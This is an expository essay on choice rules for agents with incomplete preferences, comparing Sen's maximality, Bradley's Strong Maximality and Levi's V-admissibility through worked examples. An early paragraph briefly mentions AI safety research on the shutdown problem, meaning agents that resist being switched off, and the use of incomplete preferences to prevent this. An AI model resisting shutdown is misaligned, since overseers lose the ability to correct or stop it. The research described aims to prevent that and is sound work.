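# Choice Rules for Agents with Incomplete Preferences: Maximality, V-Admissibility and Changing Menus

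## Incomplete preferences and the choices they leave open

An agent has incomplete preferences when, for at least one pair of options, the agent neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. Economists and Bayesian decision theorists commonly set such agents aside by assuming a complete ranking, in which any two options are either ordered or tied, and advising the agent to choose a best option. Without a complete ranking, there may be no best option, but the agent may still have to choose. The economist Amartya Sen defended a rule called maximality, which permits any option as long as the agent prefers no other available option to it. The philosopher Isaac Levi defended V-admissibility, which permits any option that is best on at least one complete way of weighing the agent's values.

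Some AI safety researchers have turned to incomplete preferences because of the shutdown problem, which is how to build capable artificial agents that do not resist being switched off. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* recounts that Elliott Thornley's 2023 proposal for solving this problem relies on incomplete preferences. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes work on training agents that have preferences only between histories of the same length.

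### Indifference and preferential gaps

Suppose a woman could succeed as either a clarinettist (X) or a lawyer (Y), and prefers neither career to the other. She prefers Y+, the same legal career with a slightly higher salary, to Y, but still has no preference between X and Y+. The philosopher Joseph Raz used a choice between these two careers in 1986. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces similar arguments about preferences to Leonard Savage in 1954, Duncan Luce in 1958 and Ronald de Sousa in 1974.

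A lack of preference can be either indifference or a preferential gap. An agent is indifferent between two options when any improvement or worsening of either one would produce a preference. Most people are indifferent between two ten-pound notes, since adding a penny to either would make them prefer it. An agent has a preferential gap between two options when the lack of preference remains after some improvement or worsening of one of them. The woman has a gap between X and Y, because improving Y to Y+ still leaves her without a preference. She also has a gap between X and Y+, because worsening Y+ to Y still leaves her without one.

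Mandler (2025) distinguishes indifference from a preferential gap without referring to improvements. On his definition, an agent is indifferent between two options when she prefers exactly the same things to each of them, and prefers each of them to exactly the same things. The woman is not indifferent between X and Y, because she prefers Y+ to Y but not to X. Mandler finds this definition equivalent to one about trades. Swapping indifferent options never turns a harmless series of trades into a harmful one, but swapping options across a gap can. The woman might trade Y+ for X and then X for Y, with no preference against either trade, and end up with a career she likes less than the one she started with.

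The step from the trio to a gap relies on transitivity, the principle that if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Someone who wants to keep preferences complete could give up transitivity instead, and call the woman indifferent both between X and Y and between X and Y+. Indifference does seem to be intransitive in some well-known cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* describes a row of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the one before. A drinker who cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups may count each neighbouring pair as equally good and still prefer the first cup to the last. But the coffee case depends on differences too small to notice. The woman prefers Y+ to Y because she notices the extra salary and wants it, so imperceptibility cannot explain why the extra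 salary does not make her prefer Y+ to X.

She may have a full ranking that she has not found yet. The same encyclopedia entry calls this kind of incompleteness uniquely resolvable, because more information or reflection would uncover that ranking. In other cases, several resolutions are possible and nothing yet determines which one the agent will reach. In still others, there may be none, as for someone who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. The kind of incompleteness affects how she should prepare for the decision, but identifying it does not give her a ranking to act on today.

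How common gaps are among real people depends on what one counts as a preference. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, count an attraction as a preference only if it stays the same over a reasonable time and through irrelevant changes of context. On that definition, they take experiments to refute completeness. In one experiment they cite, psychologists offered two programmes for a polluted beach, a full clean-up for $750,000 a year and a partial one for $250,000. Of 104 people who chose directly, 48% took the full clean-up. Another 170 people stated what figure would make the programmes equally attractive, and only 12% of their answers implied a preference for the full clean-up. A defender of completeness can reply that everyone had a complete ranking and that one of the two procedures distorted it. The experiment is stronger evidence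 that expressed preferences depend on how people are asked than that any particular person has a gap.

### Partial rankings and sets of valuations

Economists usually represent preferences with a utility function, which assigns each option a number so that the agent prefers one option to another exactly when its number is higher. No such function can represent her preferences over X, Y and Y+. She prefers Y+ to Y, so the function must satisfy u(Y+) > u(Y). She has no preference between X and Y, so neither number can exceed the other, and u(X) = u(Y). The same reasoning for X and Y+ gives u(X) = u(Y+). Together, these equations imply that u(Y+) = u(Y), which contradicts the inequality. Any two real numbers are either equal or one is larger, so a single utility function always produces a complete ranking.

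One remedy is to replace the numbers with a partial ranking. Its basic relation is weak preference, written A ≽ B, which means that the agent considers A at least as good as B. The agent prefers A to B when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. She is indifferent when both hold and has a gap when neither does. A partial ranking keeps transitivity but drops completeness, the requirement that at least one of the two hold for every pair. In the trio, Y+ ≽ Y is the only weak preference between different options.

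Every partial ranking has a completion, which keeps all the agent's existing preferences and fills the gaps. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, credit the underlying theorem to Edward Szpilrajn, who published it in 1930. The trio has five completions: X can go above Y+, level with Y+, between Y+ and Y, level with Y, or below Y.

The other remedy still represents preferences with numbers but uses several functions instead of one. Each function, called a valuation, is a complete numerical ranking of the options that is consistent with the agent's values. The agent prefers x to y when every valuation gives x a strictly higher number, and she is indifferent when every valuation gives the two the same number. Two valuations are enough to represent the preferences over the trio, one with more weight on music and the other with more weight on what a legal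 career offers.

| | X (music) | Y (law) | Y+ (law, higher salary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First valuation | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Second valuation | 1 | 2 | 3 |

She prefers Y+ to Y because Y+ scores higher in both rows. X scores higher than both legal careers in the first row and lower than both in the second, so she has no preference between X and either of them.

The word "strictly" in the definition affects which options the agent prefers. Cailloux and Destercke describe methods on which an agent weakly prefers a to b whenever a is at least as good as b on every admissible model of her preferences. Suppose a fourth career ties with X on the first valuation and scores higher on the second. On these methods she prefers the fourth career to X, because it is at least as good as X on both valuations and X is not at least as good as it on both. She does not prefer it under the strict definition, because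 the two careers tie on the first valuation.

A set of valuations can also contain more information than a partial ranking. If we add a third valuation to the table, with Y+ at 3, X at 2 and Y at 1, her preferences over the three options don't change. Two agents can therefore have the same preferences over a menu even though their values allow different valuations. A choice rule based on valuations can treat these agents differently, which is impossible for a rule based only on preferences. New preferences remove valuations. *The shape of incomplete preferences*, which deals with choice under uncertainty, gives an example in which the functions representing an agent's preferences form a line segment, and two additional preferences remove its endpoints.

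### What she may choose, must choose and does choose

A menu is the finite set of options available in one choice. A choice rule specifies which options on each menu are permissible, and it may permit several. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, distinguishes the choices that an agent's preferences permit from those they make mandatory and those she actually makes. If the woman can have only Y or Y+, then Y+ is mandatory. If she can have X or Y+, both are permissible and neither is mandatory, though she will choose only one career.

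Bradley concludes from the distinction that preferences explain only part of what people do. They explain why an agent did not take Y when Y+ was on offer, but not why she took X rather than Y+. That depends on other things, such as the framing of the choice or social convention. Bradley also concludes that observers learn less from behaviour than economists have often supposed. A person who takes a banana when an apple is available has shown that her preferences allowed the banana, but they may have allowed the apple too. People always pick something when they have to choose, but this does not show that their preferences are complete.

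The familiar advice to choose the best option is a choice rule. On the standard definition, which *Optimization and Beyond* (2024) sets out, an option is best in a menu when it is at least as good as every option there. If preferences are complete and contain no cycles, every finite menu has a best option. The menu of X and Y has none, because neither is at least as good as the other, so the rule permits no choice from it. The rule breaks down when no single option is at least as good as all the rest. An agent with incomplete preferences can still follow it in other menus. For example, someone who prefers A to each of B, C, D and E can choose A without ranking the other four.

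Bradley thinks an empty verdict is plainly wrong, because an agent who cannot compare two options should normally be free to take either. *Optimization and Beyond* instead classes such a menu as a hard choice, in which the agent has no rationally justified option, and rejects Sen's rule as a way to resolve it. Yet, as Sen (1997) observes in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, a person may have to choose whether or not she has finished judging. Doing nothing is often another option on the menu, with its own consequences.

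### Preferences that change and permissions that change

An agent's choices can vary with the menu for two different reasons, which people often confuse. One is that her preferences vary with the menu. Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) gives a well-known example. A dinner guest politely takes nothing rather than the last apple in the fruit basket, but she would have taken an apple had there been two. The extra apple, which she would have left in the basket, reverses her choice between an apple and nothing. Her choices fail the usual tests of consistency, although they make sense. Sen concludes that we cannot judge whether choices are consistent without referring to something beyond them, such as the chooser's aims, values or norms.

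On one reading, the guest prefers an apple to nothing unless it is the last one, in which case she prefers nothing. Sen's later paper allows for such preferences, which depend on the act of choosing as well as on what the chooser ends up with. Bossert and Suzumura instead give the guest one fixed preference. She would always like an apple, but a norm forbids her to choose it from certain menus, so she takes the best option the norm allows. Her preferences can also stay fixed if we describe the options more finely, so that taking the last apple and taking one of two apples count as different acts.

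Information can produce a similar reversal. In another of Sen's examples, a man would accept a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but he stays home when the acquaintance also offers cocaine. He has learned something about the acquaintance from the longer menu, so he now sees having tea there as a different outcome.

Suppose the woman choosing between the two careers may choose either X or Y. The law firm then raises its offer, which adds Y+ to the menu and leaves Y on it. She may still choose X, but she may no longer choose Y, because Y+, which she already preferred to Y, is now available. Her preferences have not changed, she has learned nothing new about music or law, and no norm of politeness is involved.

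This could not have happened if she had been indifferent between X and Y, because preferring Y+ to Y would then have meant preferring it to X as well, and Y+ would have ruled out both. Because she instead has a preferential gap between X and Y, adding Y+ makes Y impermissible but leaves X still permissible. Bradley describes the same pattern in general terms and regards it as what one should expect from incomplete preferences.

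The menu of X, Y and Y+ is too small to distinguish the candidate rules. Maximality and V-admissibility both exclude Y and permit X, which is best on the first valuation, and Y+, which is best on the second. It is harder to see which options each rule permits when the menu has more options, when it includes lotteries over them, or when the agent faces a sequence of menus. Which options may an agent with incomplete preferences choose, and does the answer depend on what else is available?

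## Maximality: choosing anything that nothing available is preferred to

Maximality permits an option when the agent prefers no other option on the menu to it. Let x ≻ y mean that the agent prefers x to y. For a menu S, the permissible options are

M(S) = {x ∈ S : there is no y ∈ S with y ≻ x}.

An option can be permissible without being preferred to any other option. If the woman choosing between music and law were also offered a job as a lighthouse keeper, and could not compare it with any of the others, she could permissibly choose it from any menu that included it. In the trio, M(S) contains X and Y+ but not Y.

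Every finite menu has at least one permissible option as long as strict preference has no cycles, meaning that no chain x₁ ≻ x₂ ≻ … ≻ xₙ ends with xₙ ≻ x₁. Suppose the agent starts with any option on the menu and keeps moving to one she prefers until there is none. She can never return to an option she has left, because that would complete a cycle. Since the menu is finite, she must eventually stop, and the option where she stops is permissible. The woman moves from Y to Y+ and stops there, or stops immediately if she starts from X. If strict preference is also transitive, the agent prefers the option where she stops to every option she left on the way, so for every excluded option there is a permissible one she prefers.

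Maximality may permit nothing if an agent's preferences contain a cycle. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no permissible option when the menu contains only those three. Richard Bradley notes that maximality permits at least one option from every finite menu if and only if the agent's preferences contain no cycles.

Seamus Bradley proves in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* (2015) that maximality agrees with the advice to choose the best option whenever there is a best option and weak preference is transitive. Suppose b is best and m is permissible. Then b ≽ m, because b is best. Because m is permissible, the agent does not prefer b to m, so m ≽ b as well. Since b is at least as good as everything on the menu, m is too, by transitivity, so m is also best. Bradley also proves that maximality is the most permissive rule that never lets the agent choose an option when she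 prefers another available one. Any such rule must select from within M(S), so disputes about maximality are mostly about whether she should exclude more options.

### The donkey and the haystacks

Sen argues for maximality with the story of Buridan's ass, in a passage that *Optimization and Beyond* quotes at length. The donkey starved because it could not decide which of two haystacks was better. In Sen's version, it cannot rank the haystacks, so neither is best, and it will starve if it holds out for a best option. But it prefers each haystack to starving, and there is no option it prefers to either haystack. Maximality therefore permits choosing either haystack and forbids starving. Sen finds the usual version, in which the donkey is indifferent between the haystacks, less interesting because both are then best options and the donkey loses nothing by taking either.

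On this argument, the donkey needs only an option that it does not know to be worse than another, even if more thought would let it rank the haystacks.

*Optimization and Beyond* replies that the harm of starving is itself a reason to rank the haystacks equally, which would give the donkey a best option. But that harm shows only that each haystack is better than nothing, not how the two compare with each other. If they had become equally good, adding a handful of hay to one would make that one better, and hunger gives us no reason to expect that.

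The donkey could still treat the haystacks as if they were equally good. Sen proves that maximality always permits the same options as choosing a best option after replacing every preferential gap with a tie. In the trio, this ties X with both Y and Y+ while leaving Y+ above Y. The resulting relation is not transitive, so it is not a completion. The ties show which choices are permissible and do not imply indifference.

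*Optimization and Beyond* also objects that maximality leaves no room for hard choices, in which no option is rationally justified. Its main example is Sophie's Choice, in which a Nazi guard makes a prisoner choose which one of her two children will live. She presumably cannot rank the two outcomes, so maximality permits either. The paper calls it counterintuitive that she has any justified choice.

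The paper supports this by proving that maximality is inconsistent with two principles. The first is that hard choices exist. The second is that adding an option to a menu that is not hard cannot make it hard if the agent could justifiably choose between the new option and each one she might have chosen before. Under maximality, any menu of one or two options has a permissible option, since two options cannot form a cycle of strict preference. We can build every larger finite menu by adding options one at a time, so the second principle implies that none of them is hard, which contradicts the first.

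The proof uses maximality only for menus of one or two options, so maximality adds little to the disagreement about Sophie. Someone who thinks she may choose either child will deny that hard choices exist in the paper's sense. They can still say that the choice is terrible, that her reasons do not single out one child and that she will grieve whichever she chooses, without implying that either choice would be a rational mistake.

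The paper recommends further inquiry when more information might close a gap in an agent's preferences. It describes a doctor who cannot rank prescribing an unproven drug for COVID-19 against not prescribing it. But a doctor who waits for the trials has chosen not to prescribe for now, so waiting belongs on the menu with the other options. If she prefers waiting to acting at once, maximality already excludes acting at once.

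### Strong Maximality

Richard Bradley thinks that maximality permits too much for some agents whose preferences are not transitive. He holds that if an agent is indifferent between two available options, then either both are permissible or neither is. Maximality can violate this requirement, as in his example of a teacher who knows her students' scores only to within a range.

| | Maths | English |
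|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher counts one student as better than another at a subject only if their ranges do not overlap. Ann is better than Bob at maths and level with him in English, so the teacher ranks Ann above Bob. Carol is better than Bob at maths but worse in English, so the teacher ranks them equally. Ann's and Carol's ranges overlap in both subjects, and the teacher leaves them unranked. Her ranking is therefore not transitive, since it places Ann at least as high as Bob and Bob at least as high as Carol, but does not place Ann at least as high as Carol.

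Suppose she has to give one of them a prize. Maximality permits Ann and Carol, because she ranks nobody above either of them. It excludes Bob, even though she ranks him equally with Carol. Strong Maximality, Bradley's alternative, excludes options in stages:

1. Exclude every option to which the agent prefers something on the menu. Bob goes, because the teacher ranks Ann above him.
2. Exclude every remaining option that she regards with indifference to an excluded one. Carol goes, because the teacher ranks her equally with Bob.
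3. Repeat the previous step until it excludes nothing more. The teacher is not indifferent between Ann and anyone else, so Ann stays and gets the prize.

This may seem to reintroduce transitivity implicitly, but Bradley replies that the procedure never compares Ann with Carol. If Bob withdraws, the teacher may give the prize to either Ann or Carol, which she could not do if she had concluded that Ann was better. But the example depends on her ranking Bob and Carol equally when each is better at one subject. If she left them unranked instead, as many people would, her only preference would be for Ann over Bob, so her ranking would be transitive and both rules would permit choosing either Ann or Carol.

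The teacher's preferences satisfy a weaker condition called Suzumura consistency, which requires that if x₁ ≽ x₂ ≽ … ≽ xₙ, then the agent does not prefer xₙ to x₁. Bradley cites a result that a relation has a completion exactly when it meets this condition. Every completion of the teacher's ranking keeps Ann above Bob and Bob level with Carol, so it places Ann above Carol. Carol, whom Strong Maximality excludes, therefore could not come first on any completion.

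Bradley proves that Strong Maximality permits something from every finite menu exactly when preferences are Suzumura consistent. The coffee drinker from earlier, who is indifferent between neighbouring cups but prefers the first to the thousandth, shows how it can permit nothing. Strong Maximality excludes the thousandth cup, then the 999th because he is indifferent between it and the thousandth, and so on until no cups are left. Maximality still permits the first cup. Bradley would answer that the drinker's preferences are irrational, but his only failing is that he can't taste a single grain of sugar, so Maximality seems the better rule for him.

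The two rules agree whenever weak preference is transitive. Suppose Strong Maximality excludes x because a chain of indifference leads from x to some option z, and the agent prefers y to z. By transitivity, she is indifferent between x and z. Since y ≽ z and z ≽ x, y ≽ x. If x ≽ y also held, then z ≽ x would give z ≽ y, which contradicts her preference for y over z. She therefore prefers y to x, so maximality excludes x as well. Weak preference derived from a set of valuations by the strict definition given earlier is always transitive, so the two rules always agree under that definition.

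### Rejecting some options without endorsing the rest

Seamus Bradley defends maximality as a rule for rejecting options. He distinguishes two readings of a choice rule. On the stronger reading, permitting an option means endorsing it, and the agent should be equally happy with every permitted option. On the weaker reading, the rule identifies options with a serious flaw and implies nothing about the merits of the others. For example, a vegetarian who crosses every meat dish off a menu need not think the remaining dishes are equally good. Bradley accepts maximality only on the weaker reading, as a necessary but possibly insufficient condition for rational choice.

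His agents are unsure of the probabilities and represent their beliefs with a set of probability functions. Each function gives every bet an expected value, the average of its possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities, and so serves as a valuation. The agent prefers one bet to another if its expected value is at least as high on every function and higher on some. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, requires the expected value to be higher on every function. He argues that maximality's main attraction is that it does not add preferences the agent lacks. Any other rule based on pairwise preferences between expected values would require the agent to prefer one act to another even though some of her probability functions do not rank it higher.

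Bradley concedes that maximality lets through some bets he would like to exclude. Suppose nothing is known about a coin's bias, and the agent can have either of these bets:

- a: £1 if the next toss lands heads.
- b′: £1.01 if the next ten tosses all land heads, and 1p otherwise.

If the coin is fair, a is worth 50p and b′ is worth about 1p. But b′ has the higher expected value if the probability of heads is below about 1% or above about 99.9%. Her set includes those probabilities, so she does not prefer a to b′, and maximality permits b′.

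Bradley thinks the available stricter rules are worse than maximality. E-admissibility, the version of V-admissibility for sets of probabilities, requires a bet to be best on at least one probability function in the set. This does not exclude b′, which is best if the coin always lands tails. E-admissibility can also forbid a bet on a menu of three but permit it against each of the other two alone, which Bradley counts as a further fault. Choosing the bet with the highest minimum expected value can lead the agent to take a bet despite preferring another. Minimising the largest possible shortfall from the best available bet does exclude b′, but this rule also has consistency problems when the menu changes.

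This is an argument by elimination, and its force depends on how bad each fault is. Someone who finds it absurd to permit b′ may prefer to give up one of Bradley's consistency conditions. The argument does support using maximality as a first filter, since every rule that respects the agent's preferences excludes all the options that maximality excludes.

### Overlapping intervals

A more extreme case than the bet on ten heads involves an option A with a value somewhere in the interval [1, 10 000] and an option B with a value somewhere in [−10 000, 1.0001]. The intervals overlap only between 1 and 1.0001. But A might be worth 1 while B is worth 1.0001, so it seems maximality cannot rank A above B and must permit both. A rule that allows B here looks far too permissive.

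But the intervals alone do not determine whether the agent prefers A. Each valuation scores both options together, and different sets of valuations can produce the same two intervals.

| | Value of A | Value of B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, valuation 1 | 1 | −10 000 | A |
| First agent, valuation 2 | 10 000 | 1.0001 | A |
| Second agent, valuation 1 | 10 000 | −10 000 | A |
| Second agent, valuation 2 | 1 | 1.0001 | B |

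For the first agent, whatever raises the value of A also raises the value of B, and A has the higher value on both valuations. She prefers A, so maximality excludes B. The second agent has the same two intervals, but one of her valuations gives A its lowest value and B its highest. She has no preference, so both options are permissible. An even simpler case is a choice between an option and its exact duplicate. Their intervals overlap completely, yet the agent is indifferent between them because they have the same value on every valuation.

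Requiring the intervals not to overlap gives a different rule, which Seamus Bradley calls interval dominance. It permits an option only if the option's lowest value is at least as high as the highest value of every other option. The philosopher Henry Kyburg once proposed a rule of this kind, and Bradley rejects it because it often permits nothing. The rule would permit neither A nor B, even for the first agent.

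The objection still applies to the second agent. She may take B, although A could be better by 20 000 and B could be better by at most 0.0001. Her defenders can answer that the intervals may be wide because her values are indeterminate. If one valuation were correct and she had not yet identified it, she could ask how likely each candidate was and how bad a mistake would be, and she would surely take A. But if her values leave both valuations open, neither is the correct one, and to prefer A she would have to give them weights that her values do not provide. If she thinks the valuation favouring B is too far-fetched, she can remove it from the set. She then prefers A, and maximality excludes B.

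A tiny change in where the set ends can therefore change which options are permissible. If A's lowest value were 1.0002 instead of 1, A would be better than B on both valuations, and B would become impermissible. An agent whose values are vague enough to leave such wide intervals is unlikely to have boundaries that precise.

Her defenders can also say that rejecting an option needs a reason, which is how Bradley reads the rule. Maximality does not recommend B, and she can always choose A without breaking it. Her critics will say that the difference between 20 000 and 0.0001 is such a reason. That is hard to deny if both valuations use the same units, as they do when an agent is certain what outcomes are worth and unsure only of their probabilities, but it is less clear when the valuations express conflicting values. We could multiply every number on the woman's music valuation by a million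 without changing how it ranks the careers, but the valuation would then seem to show a far larger loss from choosing law. The objection to maximality is therefore stronger when beliefs are uncertain than when values conflict.

*A note against the maximality rule*, an essay published around the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), argues that the rule lets the most extreme valuations determine what is permitted. In its example, the agent thinks the probability that a pause in AI development would reduce existential risk is between 0.45 and 0.65. Supporting a pause is better at 0.65 and opposing it is better at 0.45, so maximality permits either, along with doing nothing. The essay objects that the agent might as well have assigned even odds, since it makes no difference to what she may do that most of the range is above 0.5.

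The lean matters once the payoffs change. Suppose supporting a pause is worth 1 if it reduces the risk and −1 if it does not, while doing nothing is worth 0. At a probability of 0.45, the bottom of her range, support has an expected value of −0.1. A bonus of 0.15 would make its expected value positive across the whole range, so she would prefer it to doing nothing. If her range were 0.35 to 0.55, the same bonus would not be enough, because the expected value at 0.35 is −0.3. Someone who assigned even odds would need only the smallest bonus. But the essay is right that probabilities inside the range make no difference in this example, because only the endpoints determine whether she prefers support to doing nothing.

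Mogensen applies maximality to charitable giving. He cites GiveWell's 2018 estimate that the Against Malaria Foundation saves a young child's life for about $4,500, while the Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 to grant a wish to a seriously ill child. The comparison becomes hard once one includes effects on population size and politics that may continue for centuries. Mogensen argues that the evidence on those effects is so unclear that a donor who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer either charity. One could take this as a reason to reject maximality, or as an accurate account of how little we know about the distant consequences of our actions.

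Mogensen's first objection to maximality is that it can permit an option that is not best on any of the agent's valuations. This can happen when a menu has more than two options, because each valuation may rank a different rival above that option. The objection does not depend on wide intervals.

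## V-admissibility: choosing what is best on some valuation

V-admissibility excludes any option that is not best on at least one of the agent's valuations. Let V be her set of valuations, and let v(x) be the number that valuation v gives to option x. For a menu S, the permissible options are

A(S) = {x ∈ S : there is a v in V such that v(x) ≥ v(y) for every y ∈ S}.

To apply the rule, we take each valuation in turn, find the option or options with the highest number, and collect the results.

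Suppose, as before, that she prefers one option to another only when every valuation gives the first a higher number. Under maximality, x is permissible if, for each rival, x does at least as well on some valuation, which can be different for each rival. V-admissibility is stricter because it requires a single valuation on which x does at least as well as all its rivals. The two rules always agree on menus of two, because x then has only one rival.

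### Values in unresolved conflict

The rule comes from Levi's *Hard Choices* (1986), a book about people who have to choose before they have settled a conflict among their values. Levi starts from what he calls value commitments, which can be moral principles, professional obligations, political loyalties, personal ideals or aesthetic values. Each commitment limits how the agent may evaluate her options. The evaluations that all her commitments permit make up what Levi calls her value structure, and she should choose an option that comes first on at least one of them. The rule covers only the options she recognises as available.

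A commitment rarely narrows an agent's permissible evaluations to just one. In the chapter *Value Structures*, Jones owes Smith money and can repay her in cash, repay her by cheque or not repay her at all. His commitment to paying his debts ranks cash and cheque above not repaying, but it does not rank cash against cheque. Levi adds that it does not make them equal either. Jones may therefore evaluate cash as better, cheque as better or the two as equal, and he may choose either.

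Levi (2004) points out in *The Second Worst in Practical Conflict* that when two options tie for best, an agent does the best she can whichever she chooses. This is not true of the woman choosing between music and law, whose values conflict. If she becomes a clarinettist, she does what is best on one permissible way of weighing her values but not on another. Levi thinks that rationality requires no more of her until she has resolved the conflict.

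She also does not need to be confused about what she values. In *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, Levi (1999) distinguishes someone who is committed to one probability but cannot tell what it is from someone who has considered the matter and is left with more than one.

### E-admissibility

When an agent is unsure what her options will lead to, each of her valuations combines a probability function with a utility function for outcomes. Levi pairs every permissible probability function with every permissible utility function, so three probability functions and two utility functions would give her six valuations. An option is E-admissible if it has the highest expected utility on at least one valuation.

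Stewart, in *Conditional Choice with a Vacuous Second Tier*, gives an example with an urn that the economist Daniel Ellsberg made famous. The urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are yellow or blue in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball at random, and the agent, who cares only about the expected payout, can have one of these bets:

| | Red | Yellow | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
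| f | $3 | $0 | $3 |
| g | $3 | $3 | $0 |
| h | $1.50 | $1.50 | $1.50 |

If there are n blue balls, f is worth 1 + n/30 dollars and g is worth 3 − n/30. The two values add up to $4, so the better of the two bets is always worth at least $2, and h is never best. But h is better than f if there are fewer than 15 blue balls, and better than g if there are more than 45. The agent therefore prefers neither f nor g to h. Maximality permits all three bets, while E-admissibility permits only f and g.

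### The specialist options and the one in between

The same thing can happen without uncertainty. Suppose the woman can become a clarinettist (a) or a lawyer (b), or handle contracts for an orchestra (c). Her two valuations are as follows.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First valuation (music) | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Second valuation (law) | 0 | 10 | 4 |

No option scores higher than another on both valuations, so she has no preference between any two of them and maximality permits all three. V-admissibility permits a and b, because each scores highest on one valuation, but excludes c.

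V-admissibility excludes c even if every weighted average of the two valuations also counts as a valuation. Suppose she gives some weight to music and some to law, with weight w on the first valuation and 1 − w on the second. Then a scores 10w, b scores 10(1 − w) and c scores 4. The scores of a and b always add up to 10, so the better of them scores at least 5, and c is not best on any weighted average.

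In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues use the same example with the numbers divided by ten. They find a precursor of Levi's rule in Leonard Savage's work on group decisions, where he rejected a middle option of this kind.

Now suppose the orchestra job is better than she thought and scores 6 on both valuations. She still has no preference between any two of the options. If the two valuations are averaged with equal weights, a and b score 5 and c scores 6, and c is best at any weight from 0.4 to 0.6. But c is still second on each of the original valuations. V-admissibility therefore permits c if the weighted averages count as valuations and forbids it if only the original two do.

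### Should the averages count?

A set of valuations is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. Levi requires the agent's set of probability functions and her set of utility functions each to be convex.

Levi (2006), in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, argues for this with the example of a disagreement about the Iraq War. George ranks staying the course above a phased withdrawal, and a phased withdrawal above cutting and running. Tony ranks them in the reverse order. They agree about how good each outcome would be and disagree only about the probabilities. If they want to reason together without assuming that either is right, both must suspend judgment between George's probabilities and Tony's.

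Levi holds that probability judgments are neither true nor false, so George and Tony are not limited to the two probability functions they started with, as they would be if they were disputing two factual claims and agreed that exactly one was true. They should keep every preference they share, including preferences over lotteries. Given their shared utilities, the probability functions that preserve all these preferences are the weighted averages of George's and Tony's. Levi thinks all of these averages should count as permissible, because excluding some would mean taking a position on a question the two are supposed to keep open.

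In *Coherent choice functions under uncertainty*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2009) accept that a permissible option must be best on some valuation, but they do not require the agent's set of valuations to be convex. They show that the disagreement affects behaviour. If c scores 5 on both valuations, it ties for best only at equal weights, so all three options are permissible only if the agent's set includes equal weights. They use menus of this kind to prove that any two different sets of probability functions make different options permissible on some menu.

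We can also infer an agent's valuations from what she rejects. In *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices*, Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues (2022) work out which probability functions are compatible with a given list of rejections, and the resulting set need not be convex. For example, if the woman rejects c when it scores 6 on both valuations, every weight she gives music must be below 0.4 or above 0.6. If a and b are both permissible for her, her set includes weights on both sides of that gap, so it isn't convex and Levi would have to call her irrational.

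That seems harsh as a general rule, but it is hard to imagine why she would have such a hole. She could care almost entirely about music or almost entirely about law, but not about both equally. Ordinary conflicts of values are not like that, so it is reasonable to include the averages unless she has a particular reason to leave them out.

Convexity is harder to maintain when probabilities and utilities vary together. Suppose two neighbours both want a referendum, she because she wants and expects a yes vote, and he because he wants and expects a no vote. If they average their probabilities and their utilities, the referendum may no longer look worth holding, even though both favoured it. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish proved in 1989 that two such agents cannot reach a real compromise, consisting of one probability function and one utility function, that preserves everything they agree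 on. Levi replies that neighbours who suspend judgment should consider all four combinations of their beliefs and values. Her beliefs combined with his values count against the referendum, so they no longer share a preference for it. Levi accepts that the resulting set of expected utilities may not be convex, and requires convexity only of the probabilities and utilities taken separately.

### When V-admissible options are maximal

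Every V-admissible option is maximal if preference means a higher score on every valuation. If x is V-admissible, then there is a valuation v on which no option in the menu scores higher than x. If the agent preferred some available y to x, y would score higher than x on every valuation, including v. So she prefers nothing on the menu to x, and x is maximal. But some maximal options, such as c, are not V-admissible.

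The proof fails on the weaker definition, under which she can prefer one option to another even if they tie on some valuations. Suppose her only options are X and Z, the fourth career from earlier, which ties with X on the music valuation and beats it on the law valuation. V-admissibility permits her to choose X, because Z does not score higher on the music valuation, but X is not maximal, because she prefers Z.

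Anyone who uses the weaker definition should repair this fault, which is easy to do by excluding such options separately. The problem also disappears if every valuation gives some weight to both music and law, because Z then scores higher than X on all of them and both definitions exclude X.

### When the two rules coincide

Maximality and V-admissibility permit the same options from every finite menu if every completion of the agent's preferences over that menu counts as a valuation. On a finite menu, we can always represent a completion with numbers.

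One half of the proof shows that x is maximal if it comes first on some completion. If the agent preferred any available option to x, that completion would rank the option above x.

For the other half, suppose x is maximal. We can build a completion with x at the top:

1. Put x first, level with any options to which she is indifferent between it and them.
2. Take all the remaining options, and rank them below x using any completion of her preferences among them.

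The new ranking keeps her preferences within each group. It also keeps her preferences between the groups, because she considers no option in the lower group at least as good as one in the top group. If she did, then by transitivity that lower option would be at least as good as x. Since x is maximal, she would be indifferent between that option and x, and the option would be in the top group. So x is best on at least one completion.

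Levi states this result and takes it as a criticism of maximality. His rule becomes maximality only if one discards everything in the valuations except the preferences they yield and then admits every ranking compatible with those preferences. In the example with c at (4, 4), there are 13 ways to rank the three options, counting ties. The weighted averages produce seven of them. The other six are exactly the rankings that place c first or tied for first, so adding them makes c permissible.

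Some people start from complete orderings rather than numerical valuations. *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, for example, represents incomplete preferences over outcomes by the set of all complete orderings that extend them. If the menu contains only outcomes the agent is certain to get, V-admissibility on that set is equivalent to maximality. On such a menu, the two rules can select different options only when her values exclude some of these orderings.

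They often will. If the woman thinks that the orchestra job offers little of what she likes about either career, no way of weighing music against law that she accepts will rank that job first. A ranking that puts it first is compatible with her preferences only because they do not specify how far apart the options are in value.

### Second best and second worst

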